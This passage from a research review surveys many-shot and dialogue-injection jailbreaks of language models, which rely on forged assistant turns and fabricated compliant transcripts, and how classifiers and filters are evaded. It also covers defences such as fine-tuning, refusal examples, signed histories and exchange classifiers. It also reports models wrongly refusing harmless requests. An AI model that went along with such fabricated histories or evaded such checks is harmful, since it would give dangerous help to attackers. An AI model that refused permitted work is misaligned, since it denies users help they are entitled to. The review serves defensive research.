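| No earlier agreement | 36.5% | 89.8% | 46.5% | 59.0% |
| No criticism of a forged answer | 14.4% | 79.8% | 11.3% | 55.4% |

On Llama-3-8B, DIA-I depended almost completely on the system text. An attacker on a chat page would have to forge a system turn as well as assistant turns, so a service that blocked only forged system turns might stop most of this attack. Gemma 2 has no system role, so the researchers put the same text in the user's turn, and removing it made little difference.

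The earlier agreement is the part most like a demonstration, because it shows the assistant adopting a compliant attitude before the real request. It mattered for DIA-I on Llama-3-8B but had almost no effect in the other three columns. This is weak evidence about true demonstrations, however, because the agreement contains no example of the assistant answering a harmful request.

The experiment also lacks a comparison that matters for chat pages, one that keeps all the text and removes only the turn structure, for instance by putting the whole history in one plain user message. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the false turns from the effect of the persuasive text inside them.

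### Tests against defences

Meng and colleagues tested five defences on Gemma-2-9B. They measured the defence pass rate, the share of successful attacks that still worked with the defence in place.

| Defence | How it works | DIA-I | DIA-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | A classifier flags harmful prompts | 100% | 72.5% |
| Perplexity filter | A filter blocks text that looks unnatural | 100% | 100% |
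| Defensive system prompt | An optimised instruction puts safety first | 100% | 79.8% |
| Defensive prompt patch | A safety reminder follows every prompt | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| Bergeron | A second model reviews the prompt | 65.1% | 69.0% |

The pass rate leaves out attacks that had already failed without a defence, so it can be high even when the overall success rate is low. Without a defence, DIA-II succeeded on only 28.7 percent of requests to Gemma-2-9B. If 69.0 percent of those successes got past Bergeron, the overall success rate would be about 20 percent. For DIA-I, the same calculation gives about 59 percent.

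The researchers attribute the results for OpenAI Moderation and Bergeron to the last message in the attack, which looks harmless because the attacker only asks the assistant to improve its previous answer. This advantage may disappear on a chat page, where the attacker has to put the entire false history in one message, and a filter that checks that message would also check the harmful request. The pass rates from these tests may therefore be too high for the web version of the attack.

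The tests also left out models that check finished answers. Bergeron can review both prompts and answers, but the researchers used only its prompt check. They argue that services show text to users while the model is still writing, so a check on the complete answer would come too late. The omission matters because the researchers used a Llama Guard model to determine which attacks succeeded. A service that ran the same classifier on the same text, and waited for the result before showing the answer, would have blocked every answer counted as a success.

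### Whether a plain transcript is enough

Dialogue injection works only if the service accepts typed markers as real ones. But an attacker might not need real markers if a model responds to a dialogue written as ordinary text. Anthropic's study gives some reason to suspect that models do, since its researchers sent each set of fabricated exchanges as a single query, with a plain label before each speaker's words.

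The researchers' standard labels matched the ones Anthropic had used in training, so the model could have read them as true turn boundaries. But the insult attack also worked with unfamiliar labels. As the number of examples grew, the model's internal representations of those labels became more like its representations of the real user and assistant labels. A long transcript may therefore teach the model to treat unfamiliar labels as turn boundaries.

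Wei, Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether a model mistakes typed text for its own history. They gave each model a short real conversation, followed by a user message that contained a second, invented one. They then asked the model to repeat its most recent reply. If it repeated the invented reply, the injection had worked.

GPT-3.5 repeated the invented reply in 96 percent of tests when the text used Vicuna's labels, which are ordinary words, and in 88 percent when it used OpenAI's own markers. Llama-3-8B repeated it in 90 percent of tests with Vicuna's labels. Gemma-2-9B did so in only 1 percent of tests with Vicuna's labels, but in 99 percent with OpenAI's markers. These rates exclude conversations that the model couldn't recall correctly even in its real format. The researchers simulated the chat page through an API, limiting themselves to changing one user message.

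A second experiment used two invented exchanges in which the assistant agreed with a stereotype. The researchers tested the exchanges with speaker labels found by an automated search, and again with blank spaces in place of the labels. With the labels, models often agreed with further stereotypes that they normally rejected, but with blank spaces only Vicuna-13B changed its answers much. The dialogue format itself therefore affected the answers, at least with two examples, and the labels did not have to be the model's real markers.

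Results for harmful requests were less consistent. Wei, Zhao and colleagues added false histories to three existing jailbreaks, and the best combination had a success rate of 98 percent on GPT-3.5 and 86 percent on Llama-3-8B. They measured success by searching for refusal phrases, and the combination also disguised sensitive words, so these figures don't measure the effect of a false history alone. In one test on Vicuna-7B, adding harmful demonstrations lowered the success rate from 66 to 37 percent, possibly because the examples made the harmful intent easier to notice.

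Plain labels may also weaken the attack, as substitute labels did on harmful questions in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests. Even if a model treats a transcript as conversation history, it might therefore give fewer harmful answers than it would after real turns.

The API barrier looks weaker than Anthropic's statement suggests, but none of these studies measured how much weaker it is for a demonstration jailbreak on a chat page. An experiment could measure this by comparing several versions that use the same model, fabricated exchanges and final requests.

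| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Final request alone | Measures how often the model complies without examples |
| Exchanges as separate API turns | Measures the attack with full control of the history |
| Exchanges as a labelled script in one message | Shows whether plain text is enough |
| The same script without speaker labels | Separates the dialogue format from the content |

A small gap between the second and third versions would mean that API access adds little. The experiment would have to test both short and long sets of examples, because Anthropic's results suggest that a model may need many examples to learn unfamiliar labels. It would also need a fairly large set of requests, since with only 100 in each version, chance could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points.

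*Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight deployed systems using 150 real cybersecurity requests. One part of the study kept the final request word for word but varied an invented earlier assistant response, both in its attitude towards helping and in how closely it related to the task. Three cybersecurity experts reviewed the templates for the conversation histories. A study building on this design could compare real conversation turns with a typed script to test how much the attack depends on API access.

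The final step would be to repeat the script version on actual chat pages. An API test leaves out the page's message limit, its hidden system prompt and any filters the service applies, any of which could stop an attack that works on the model alone.

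## Training models to resist demonstrations

Much of the protection against attackers who can write any conversation history has to come from the model's training. In Anthropic's power law, training can raise the intercept, so the attacker needs a longer prompt, or reduce the exponent, so each added example helps less.

To protect a model at any prompt length, training would have to bring the exponent close to zero or raise the floor $K$.

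### Ordinary safety training

Anthropic first measured the effect of its normal training. The researchers took versions of a model from successive points in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then attacked each with increasing numbers of examples. They tested both kinds of training with the insult questions, and also tested reinforcement learning with deception requests. The intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall, so adding examples still weakened the model's resistance as quickly as before.

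Reinforcement learning can also change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, much like changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. That could raise the intercept without making the model safer. The researchers therefore recalculated the insult results at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. Even the most favourable temperature, 1.3, lowered the intercept only slightly compared with its rise during reinforcement learning, so temperature probably explains little of the rise.

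### Training on the attack itself

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which gave eight kinds of prompt. The model learned to give a harmless answer to all eight. In tests with up to 30 examples, this training raised the intercept but hardly changed the exponent.

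A second experiment used reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model. The researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in the training mix with attacks containing up to ten examples. The model wrote its own answers, and a preference model scored them, penalising the harmful ones. The intercept again rose and the exponent stayed about the same. Devoting as much as half of the training mix to attacks made no qualitative difference. The floor did not shift significantly in either experiment.

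These results concern the probability of particular harmful answers, so they don't show how often the trained models would have complied. Anthropic also left open the possibility that a qualitatively different training method would work better.

An appendix to the study describes a simplified model of in-context learning that may help explain why the exponent is hard to move. In it, one attention head takes a summary $v_i$ from each of $n$ examples and passes on their average:

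$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Later layers turn this average into a probability of a harmful answer, $f(h_n)$. With only a few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones the attacker picked. With many, it settles near a fixed value $v$, and the expected probability is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f(h_n)] \approx f(v) + \frac{c}{n}$$

where $c$ depends on how much the summaries vary and on the shape of $f$. The $1/n$ comes from the averaging. Safety training that altered only the later layers would change $f(v)$ and $c$ but leave the exponent at 1. If real models worked like this, the best target for training would be $f(v)$, the probability that remains after an unlimited number of examples. The researchers did not test whether they do.

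### When a higher intercept is enough

The benefit of a higher intercept depends on the context window. If the floor is zero, raising $\log C$ by one unit multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by $e^{1/\alpha}$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.25 and an attack needs 500 examples of 270 tokens each, or 135,000 tokens. Raising the intercept by one unit multiplies the number of examples needed by $e^4$, or about 55. The attack then needs around 27,000 examples, or more than seven million tokens, which would not fit in a one-million-token context window.

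If the attacker adds another jailbreak technique that lowers the intercept by half a unit, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. The prompt shrinks to roughly a million tokens, which makes the attack barely possible again. Anthropic found that many-shot prompts work better in combination with other attacks, so it doubted that a higher intercept would be a lasting solution. Developers could also shorten the context window, but that would make the model less useful for everyone.

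### A flatter slope on a small model

Ackerman and Panickssery had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2025. They fine-tuned all of the model's weights on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults, and each attack ended with the assistant refusing the harmful request or replying politely. The model learned only from this last reply. Others were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational and in-context learning abilities.

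Half of the training attacks used the model's real role markers. The other half put a script with made-up speaker labels inside the user's message, as an attacker might if a service sanitised user input by stripping out real role markers.

The researchers tested sanitisation and fine-tuning separately and together. They used 100 requests from each of four sets and up to 48 examples per attack. Two of the sets came from the same sources as the training attacks, but the test items were new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was appropriate. The table gives the share of inappropriate answers, averaged over the two judges.

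| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sanitisation alone almost completely stopped the attack on harmful questions, but it may work less well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model has trouble reading unfamiliar labels as a conversation, which a larger model might be able to do. Altered labels also seemed to make the insult attack on Anthropic's model slightly stronger. Sanitisation can't help when an attacker runs the model locally or uses an API that accepts past assistant turns. Fine-tuning still works in those cases, unless the attacker retrains an open model to undo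 it.

The next table gives the slope of the power law, measured on the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A negative slope means that added examples make harmful answers more likely.

| Test set | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
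| Harmful questions, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

On all four sets, fine-tuning made the slope significantly flatter than with no defence. On three of them, adding examples no longer made harmful answers more likely. The exception, oddly, was the set of harmful questions from the same source as the training data.

Ackerman and Panickssery estimated from that remaining slope that the fine-tuned model would start to give harmful answers at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send one that long.

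The estimate is also rough because it assumes that harmful answers begin when the negative log-likelihood falls to about 1.0 per token. With sanitisation alone, the original model was slightly below that level after 48 examples but gave almost no inappropriate answers.

### Does this overturn the earlier result?

In the 2025 study, fine-tuning changed the exponent in at least one model, which it had not done in Anthropic's experiments. The study does not show that fine-tuning protects a model against attacks much longer than those in its training data.

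Anthropic trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested the supervised version with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested with up to 48 examples, which was within the range of their training attacks. Both results could be correct if training mainly protects a model up to about the length of the attacks it was trained on, as Ma and colleagues also suspected.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the made-up labels in the training data. They report that without these labels, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The two studies also differed in the model, the data and the length of the training attacks, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Training copies of one model on attacks of different maximum lengths, then testing them all with hundreds of examples, could help show how much attack length mattered.

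Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might turn downwards again in longer prompts. They think this is unlikely because Anthropic saw no change of slope up to hundreds of examples. They also suggest that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if it occurred. But Anthropic saw the steady slope in models without this training, so it is weak evidence about how the slope behaves after training has changed it.

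Training a model to reject a pattern of harmful answers might also fail against attacks that contain no harmful answers. Kim and colleagues found that Llama models were especially vulnerable to very long prompts made of harmless exchanges, and that an attacker could even fill the prompt by repeating a single exchange. In Dai and Patel's much shorter prompts, harmless examples made Llama less compliant, so this weakness may appear only when the context is nearly full.

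### The cost to useful in-context learning

The similar power laws that Anthropic found on harmless tasks raised the worry that blocking the jailbreak would also damage useful few-shot prompting.

Some of Ackerman and Panickssery's failed experiments support this worry. They steered the model's activations along directions meant to help it distinguish its own words from the user's. Weak steering did nothing against the attack, and stronger steering also disrupted the model's normal use of context.

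Fine-tuning did much better. To measure in-context learning, the researchers gave the model up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "evens" and "odds". The prompt had no instructions, so the model could learn the rule only from the examples. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. This is good evidence that training can weaken the attack without destroying in-context learning in general, although the number puzzles in the training data may have helped the model on this test.

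The other costs were small:

- On MT-Bench, the score went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of ten, a difference well within chance.
- On OR-Bench, a test of excessive caution, the fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests and still refused the dangerous ones.
- In long everyday conversations, the judges rated both models' answers about equally appropriate one at a time. When they compared answers side by side, they preferred the original model. Claude chose it 53 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model 22 percent.

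The researchers thought the side-by-side preference might be due to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. They suggested that more varied conversations in the training data could correct this.

Researchers also tried training the model on the fabricated answers in the prompt, hoping it would learn to distinguish them from its own. After this training, harmful compliance rose much more slowly as demonstrations were added, but the researchers abandoned the method because it might have been teaching the model to produce the harmful text.

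In Anthropic's experiments, adding harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely after enough supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to the model having already learned what such answers look like, so the examples added no new information. A general loss of in-context learning could produce the same result. Only a test on an unfamiliar task, like the one with ones and zeros, can distinguish the two explanations.

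More general safety training has had clearer drawbacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested two methods, MTSA and MUSE, that train a model to stay safe over several turns of conversation. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the paper reports it only for MUSE.

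| Training | Many-shot success on HarmBench | GSM8K maths score | Wrongful refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 78.1 | 9% |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 74.8 | – |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 75.8 | 28% |

Both methods more than halved the attack's success rate, but the remaining rate was much higher than in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests of their own training. The studies used different requests and judges, which may explain part of the gap. Training on the exact attack would also plausibly work better than training on multi-turn conversations in general.

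None of these studies tested useful prompts that closely resemble an attack. For example, a moderation team might show a model dozens of correctly labeled threatening messages before asking it to label a new one. A model trained to distrust harmful examples could start refusing this work, even if it still handled strings of digits perfectly.

### Results for current models

Developers have published little about how well their own models resist the attack. One exception is Meta, which reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that fine-tuning neutralised many-shot attacks, even those with 256 examples.

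Independent tests on the same family of models produced much worse results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave inappropriate answers to 45 percent of one set of harmful questions in Ackerman and Panickssery's study, and the attack succeeded on 63.5 percent of HarmBench requests in Chen and colleagues' study. Differences in the requests and judges may explain some of the gap from Meta's result. Still, a developer's success against its own version of the attack evidently does not guarantee success against versions that others develop.

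A limited search of developers' system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) from 2025 and 2026 found no many-shot results. A card may include such a test under another name or within a combined jailbreak score, but a combined score would not show how resistance changes with the number of examples.

The closest independent figures come from Chen and colleagues, who also attacked larger models through their APIs. On HarmBench, the many-shot attack succeeded 10.2 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test with 256 examples, it succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent against DeepSeek-V3. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers.

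These rates are much lower than Llama's, but the main results don't include a test without examples, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed. The number of examples in the main test is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe it as a 32-example test, but elsewhere they attribute the same Llama figure to 64 examples and the same Qwen2.5-7B figure to 256. Developers have since released newer models.

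A model with a low many-shot success rate may still be vulnerable to other kinds of false or misleading context. In the same study, Crescendo, which uses real conversation turns, succeeded against GPT-4o on 46 percent of HarmBench requests and 100 percent of AdvBench requests.

Training a model to reason before it answers may also help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computing time for reasoning. The models became more robust to a variety of attacks without any training against them, and in many cases the attack success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. Reasoning could partly explain why gpt-oss-20b resisted 128 harmful examples, instead of or in addition to the specific training that Dai and Patel suspected.

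Resistance in one model may not carry over to its successors. The security company Adversa AI reports that an attack that hides harmful requests in few-shot pattern tasks never worked on GPT-5 but succeeded 60 percent of the time on GPT-5.4. Developers would therefore need to repeat many-shot tests for each release. The results would be most informative if developers also reported the length of the longest attack used in training, because only tests with longer prompts can show whether the protection extends beyond that length.

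## Checking the input and the conversation history

A company that hosts a model can defend it without retraining it by adding text to each prompt, checking that the conversation history is genuine, or using a separate classifier to look for harmful content. These defences work only if the attacker has to go through the company's service, because someone who runs the model locally can leave them out.

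### Examples of refusal

Wei and colleagues published the In-Context Defense alongside their In-Context Attack. The defence puts examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the user's message. The developer collects the refusals by sending harmful requests to an aligned model, and can reuse the same set for every user.

One or two refusals weakened several other jailbreaks. The table gives success rates on AdvBench without the defence and with two refusals. AutoDAN, like GCG, is an automated search for text that makes a model comply.

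| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings found on other models | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| GCG run against the defended model | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | – |
| AutoDAN run against the defended model | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | – |

In the last two rows, the search ran with the refusals in place, so it could find text that worked despite them. The defence still helped, but much less on Vicuna.

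The refusals added about 2 percent to Vicuna's response time and less than 1 percent to GPT-4's. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and GPT-4's rose slightly. Neither MT-Bench nor GLUE, the other test of ordinary performance, is designed to detect needless refusals.

Refusals were less effective against fabricated exchanges. With ten harmful examples, two refusals lowered Vicuna's rate from 87 to 56 percent, and with five they lowered it from 45 to 36 percent. The simplified Bayesian formula for few-shot attacks suggests why. Each harmful example adds $\Delta$ to the log-odds of a harmful continuation. If each refusal subtracts the same amount, then $k$ harmful examples and $m$ refusals give

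$$\log\frac{\lambda'}{1-\lambda'} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + (k-m)\Delta$$

where $\lambda'$ is the harmful share after all the examples. Each refusal then cancels one harmful example, and an attacker can add more examples than the developer. On Vicuna, the refusals did a little better than that. A straight-line estimate between the undefended rates for five and ten examples puts 56 percent at about six examples, so two refusals cancelled nearly four.

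A service could also choose refusals of requests that resemble the attack. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) explores this with a searchable store built from 50,000 harmful prompts. The system retrieves the four entries closest to each new request, which helps only if the search correctly identifies the type of attack.

### Warnings and where to put them

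Anthropic tested the In-Context Defense on Claude 2.0 by placing 20 example refusals before attacks of up to 205 harmful examples. Against the longest attacks, the refusals lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 61 to 54 percent. More refusals might have helped, but Anthropic considered it impractical to adjust their number to the length of each attack.

Combining two warnings did far better. The first, placed before the prompt, told the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. The second, placed after the final request, reminded the model to answer only if doing so fit its principles. Together they lowered the rate to 2 percent at 205 examples, and they also worked well on attacks with fewer examples.

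The paper's main text says these tests used deception requests, but its appendix describes 256 requests from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61 percent rate here is closer to the main experiment's four-category average at 205 examples (59 percent) than to its deception rate (73 percent).

Anthropic did not measure whether the warnings make the model less useful in ordinary use. A model that reads a warning with every message might refuse harmless questions about medicine or computer security. Anthropic also tested the two warnings only as a pair, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

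Later work suggests that it was the second. Chen and colleagues placed a single fixed refusal example at different points in an attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with these success rates:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Before the attack | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% |
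| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The same refusal had almost no effect at the start but was very effective at the end. This agrees with Dai and Patel's finding that, on several models, the examples nearest the query matter most.

With the defence, longer attacks on Llama succeeded no more than 4.2 percent of the time at any length from 32 to 256 examples. The measured drawbacks were small. Llama wrongly refused 9.2 percent of harmless requests on XSTest, up from 9.0 percent without the defence. On OKTest, a similar test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. The refusal added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.3 seconds for an In-Context Defense with ten refusals.

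Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing the attack to temporary fine-tuning. They found that as harmful examples accumulated, the model's internal representation of a fixed harmful request moved towards the region that harmless requests normally occupy, and they argue that the added refusal moves it back. This cannot be literally true of the Llama and Qwen models, which process text in order. A refusal placed after the request can affect what follows, including the answer, but not how the model represented the request itself. The measured effect may still be real, but the theory gives little reason to expect it on other models.

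The placement is also unusual because the prompt ends with a completed exchange instead of the question the model should answer. The small losses on ordinary tests suggest that these models still answered that question. Other models might do so less reliably, particularly if the service formats the addition differently.

Added text can help against forged API turns and attacks through a chat page, because the provider can insert it after everything the attacker wrote. An attacker who learns the text can try to work around it, as the automated searches did with the In-Context Defense.

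### Checking who wrote the history

Another approach is to stop attackers from forging turns. On a chat page, the most direct way to forge one is to type role markers into a message. Many models have a reserved token for each marker. A service can use these tokens only for markers that its own template adds, and split any that a user types into ordinary tokens. The model still receives the typed characters, but not the token it learned to treat as the end of a turn. A service can also delete typed markers or reject the message.

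Removing role markers from the input doesn't stop API callers, who can write assistant turns without typing any markers. Users can also imitate a conversation with plain speaker labels, and GPT-3.5 often treated an invented reply in this format as its own. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the model still insulted users in most cases after the researchers sanitised the input, until they added fine-tuning.

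To prevent forged API turns, a provider has to control or verify the conversation history. Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft, whose Context Compliance Attack relied on one forged turn, propose two ways to do this.

One defense against forged histories is to keep every conversation on the provider's server, as ordinary chat websites do. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to API users only as an option, so an attacker can still send a forged history. Making it compulsory would add storage costs, block ordinary few-shot prompting that puts examples in separate turns, and make it harder for developers to shorten a conversation.

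The second proposal is a cryptographic signature, which lets the caller keep the history while the provider detects any changes. The provider could, for example, attach a code to each answer:

$$s_i = \text{MAC}_k(s_{i-1}, u_i, a_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's message, $a_i$ is the model's answer, and $s_{i-1}$ is the code from the previous round. MAC computes a message authentication code, which requires the secret key $k$. When the caller sends the conversation back, the provider recalculates the code for each round. If someone has altered an answer, the codes no longer match and the provider can reject the request. The provider only has to store the key.

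Including the earlier code ties each answer to everything that came before it. If the provider signed each answer separately, an attacker could take a real "Yes, I can help with that" from a harmless conversation and put it after a harmful question.

Anthropic already signs its models' hidden reasoning, but not their ordinary answers. Russinovich and Salem did not build or test their proposal, so no one has measured its overhead or how many legitimate applications it would disrupt.

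The table compares the three checks, assuming that the provider applies them to every request.

| Check | Forged turns sent through an API | Real role markers typed into a message | Plain transcript inside a message | Model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralised markers | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Compulsory server-kept history | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
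| Signed history | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A plain transcript pasted into a user message gets past all three because it doesn't forge an assistant turn in the conversation history. A signature proves that the model wrote a particular assistant turn. The provider correctly records the whole transcript as the user's text, and every signature in the conversation remains valid. The model may still pick up the pattern of compliance from the transcript.

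Anthropic's many-shot prompts took this form, so a signature check would have let them all through. Neutralising speaker labels might have forced the researchers to use different labels, but results with altered labels were mixed, so the protection probably depends on the model and the subject.

None of the checks affects people who run a model themselves. Russinovich and Salem suggest changing open models so that they reject any history without a valid signature, but this would be hard to enforce. A locally run model would need to sign its own answers, so the signing key would be on the user's computer, where the user could copy it. The user could also remove the check from the software or train the model to ignore it.

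### Limiting the length of the prompt

Anthropic wrote in a 2024 blog post that the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely is to shorten the context window. A provider can impose this limit on both API and chat-page users, and it applies to transcripts as well as forged turns. Anthropic rejected the idea because users would lose the benefits of long inputs, such as asking questions about a whole book.

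A limit on the context window would also have to be very strict. It can rule out attacks with hundreds of examples, but few-shot attacks fit even in small windows. At about 270 tokens per example, the average in Anthropic's longest prompts, an 8,000-token window holds around 30 examples. With 32 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 4 and 18 percent of requests, depending on the category. Ten shorter examples fit in a 4,096-token window and succeeded on 58 percent of AdvBench requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

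A provider could instead limit how many assistant turns a caller may supply. This would not restrict long documents, but an attacker could get around it by pasting the fabricated exchanges into a user message as a transcript.

### Classifiers for prompts and answers

A classifier works on the content of a conversation, so it can in principle catch a harmful exchange whether the attacker used forged API turns, role markers or a plain transcript. Simple filters do little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama only from 63.5 to 56.5 percent.

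*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a more capable system developed by Anthropic. It uses one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on artificial data based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

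*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Some attackers hid a harmful request by scattering its parts through a harmless text. Others had the model answer in disguised language, which looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32.3 percent in the other.

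Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To reduce the computation this required, Anthropic then screened all traffic with a lighter method and sent only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on activations the protected model already produces. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

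The next table compares the versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost compared with the first row | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
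| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the compute used by the older classifiers, not of the compute used to run the model. If the older classifiers added 23.7 percent to the model's compute, as in the 2025 study, the new system would add about 0.8 percent.

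Most of the drop in Anthropic's refusal rate, from the 0.38 percent it reported in 2025 to 0.05 percent, did not come from the new architecture, since a later version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The 0.05 percent also includes any attacks that the system correctly blocked. Wrongful refusals may affect some users more than others, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

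The evidence for better security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. People testing the final system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. At the older system's rate, they would have expected about 3.7. If weaknesses turned up at random, a system no more secure than the older one would have about a 12 percent chance of showing one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme did get such answers from the version with two classifiers, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

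### Checking an answer while it streams

Most chat services show an answer as the model writes it. Some classifiers check the answer during writing, so the service can cut it off as soon as they flag it. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, checks the answer in batches of tokens. Meng and colleagues excluded answer classifiers from their defence tests on the grounds that such classifiers need the complete text, but this was already untrue of some systems when they published in March 2025.

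It is difficult to train a classifier to judge unfinished text. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Because the training labels apply to whole answers, ordinary training would treat the shared paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this in the probe with two changes. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a refusal. They also gave each position in an answer a different weight in training:

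$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, where higher values mean more harmful, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The researchers set $\tau$ to 1, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore has almost no influence on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer has a large influence, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the whole reply.

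Speed is therefore not a good reason to dismiss answer classifiers, but when an answer is streamed, the user may read part of a harmful one before the classifier reacts. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, and acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. A service could hold back a short stretch of text until the classifier has checked it, which would add a small delay.

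The classifiers' effectiveness against demonstration attacks is less clear because the main results do not separate many-shot prompts from other jailbreaks. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the researchers cut each exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic's longest many-shot prompts had almost 70,000. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are unlikely to block the fraud, hate speech and insults in many of the earlier experiments.

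Long attacks could also affect the classifiers. An exchange classifier is a language model that reads the fabricated examples along with the answer, and Rao and colleagues found that attack text sometimes misled GPT-4 acting as a judge. A probe reads the protected model's activations, which Chen and colleagues found shifted towards the harmless region as more examples were added. Anthropic trained its probe on harmful exchanges and used activations from every layer, so this shift may not affect it, but 20,000-token tests cannot rule out a problem in longer prompts.
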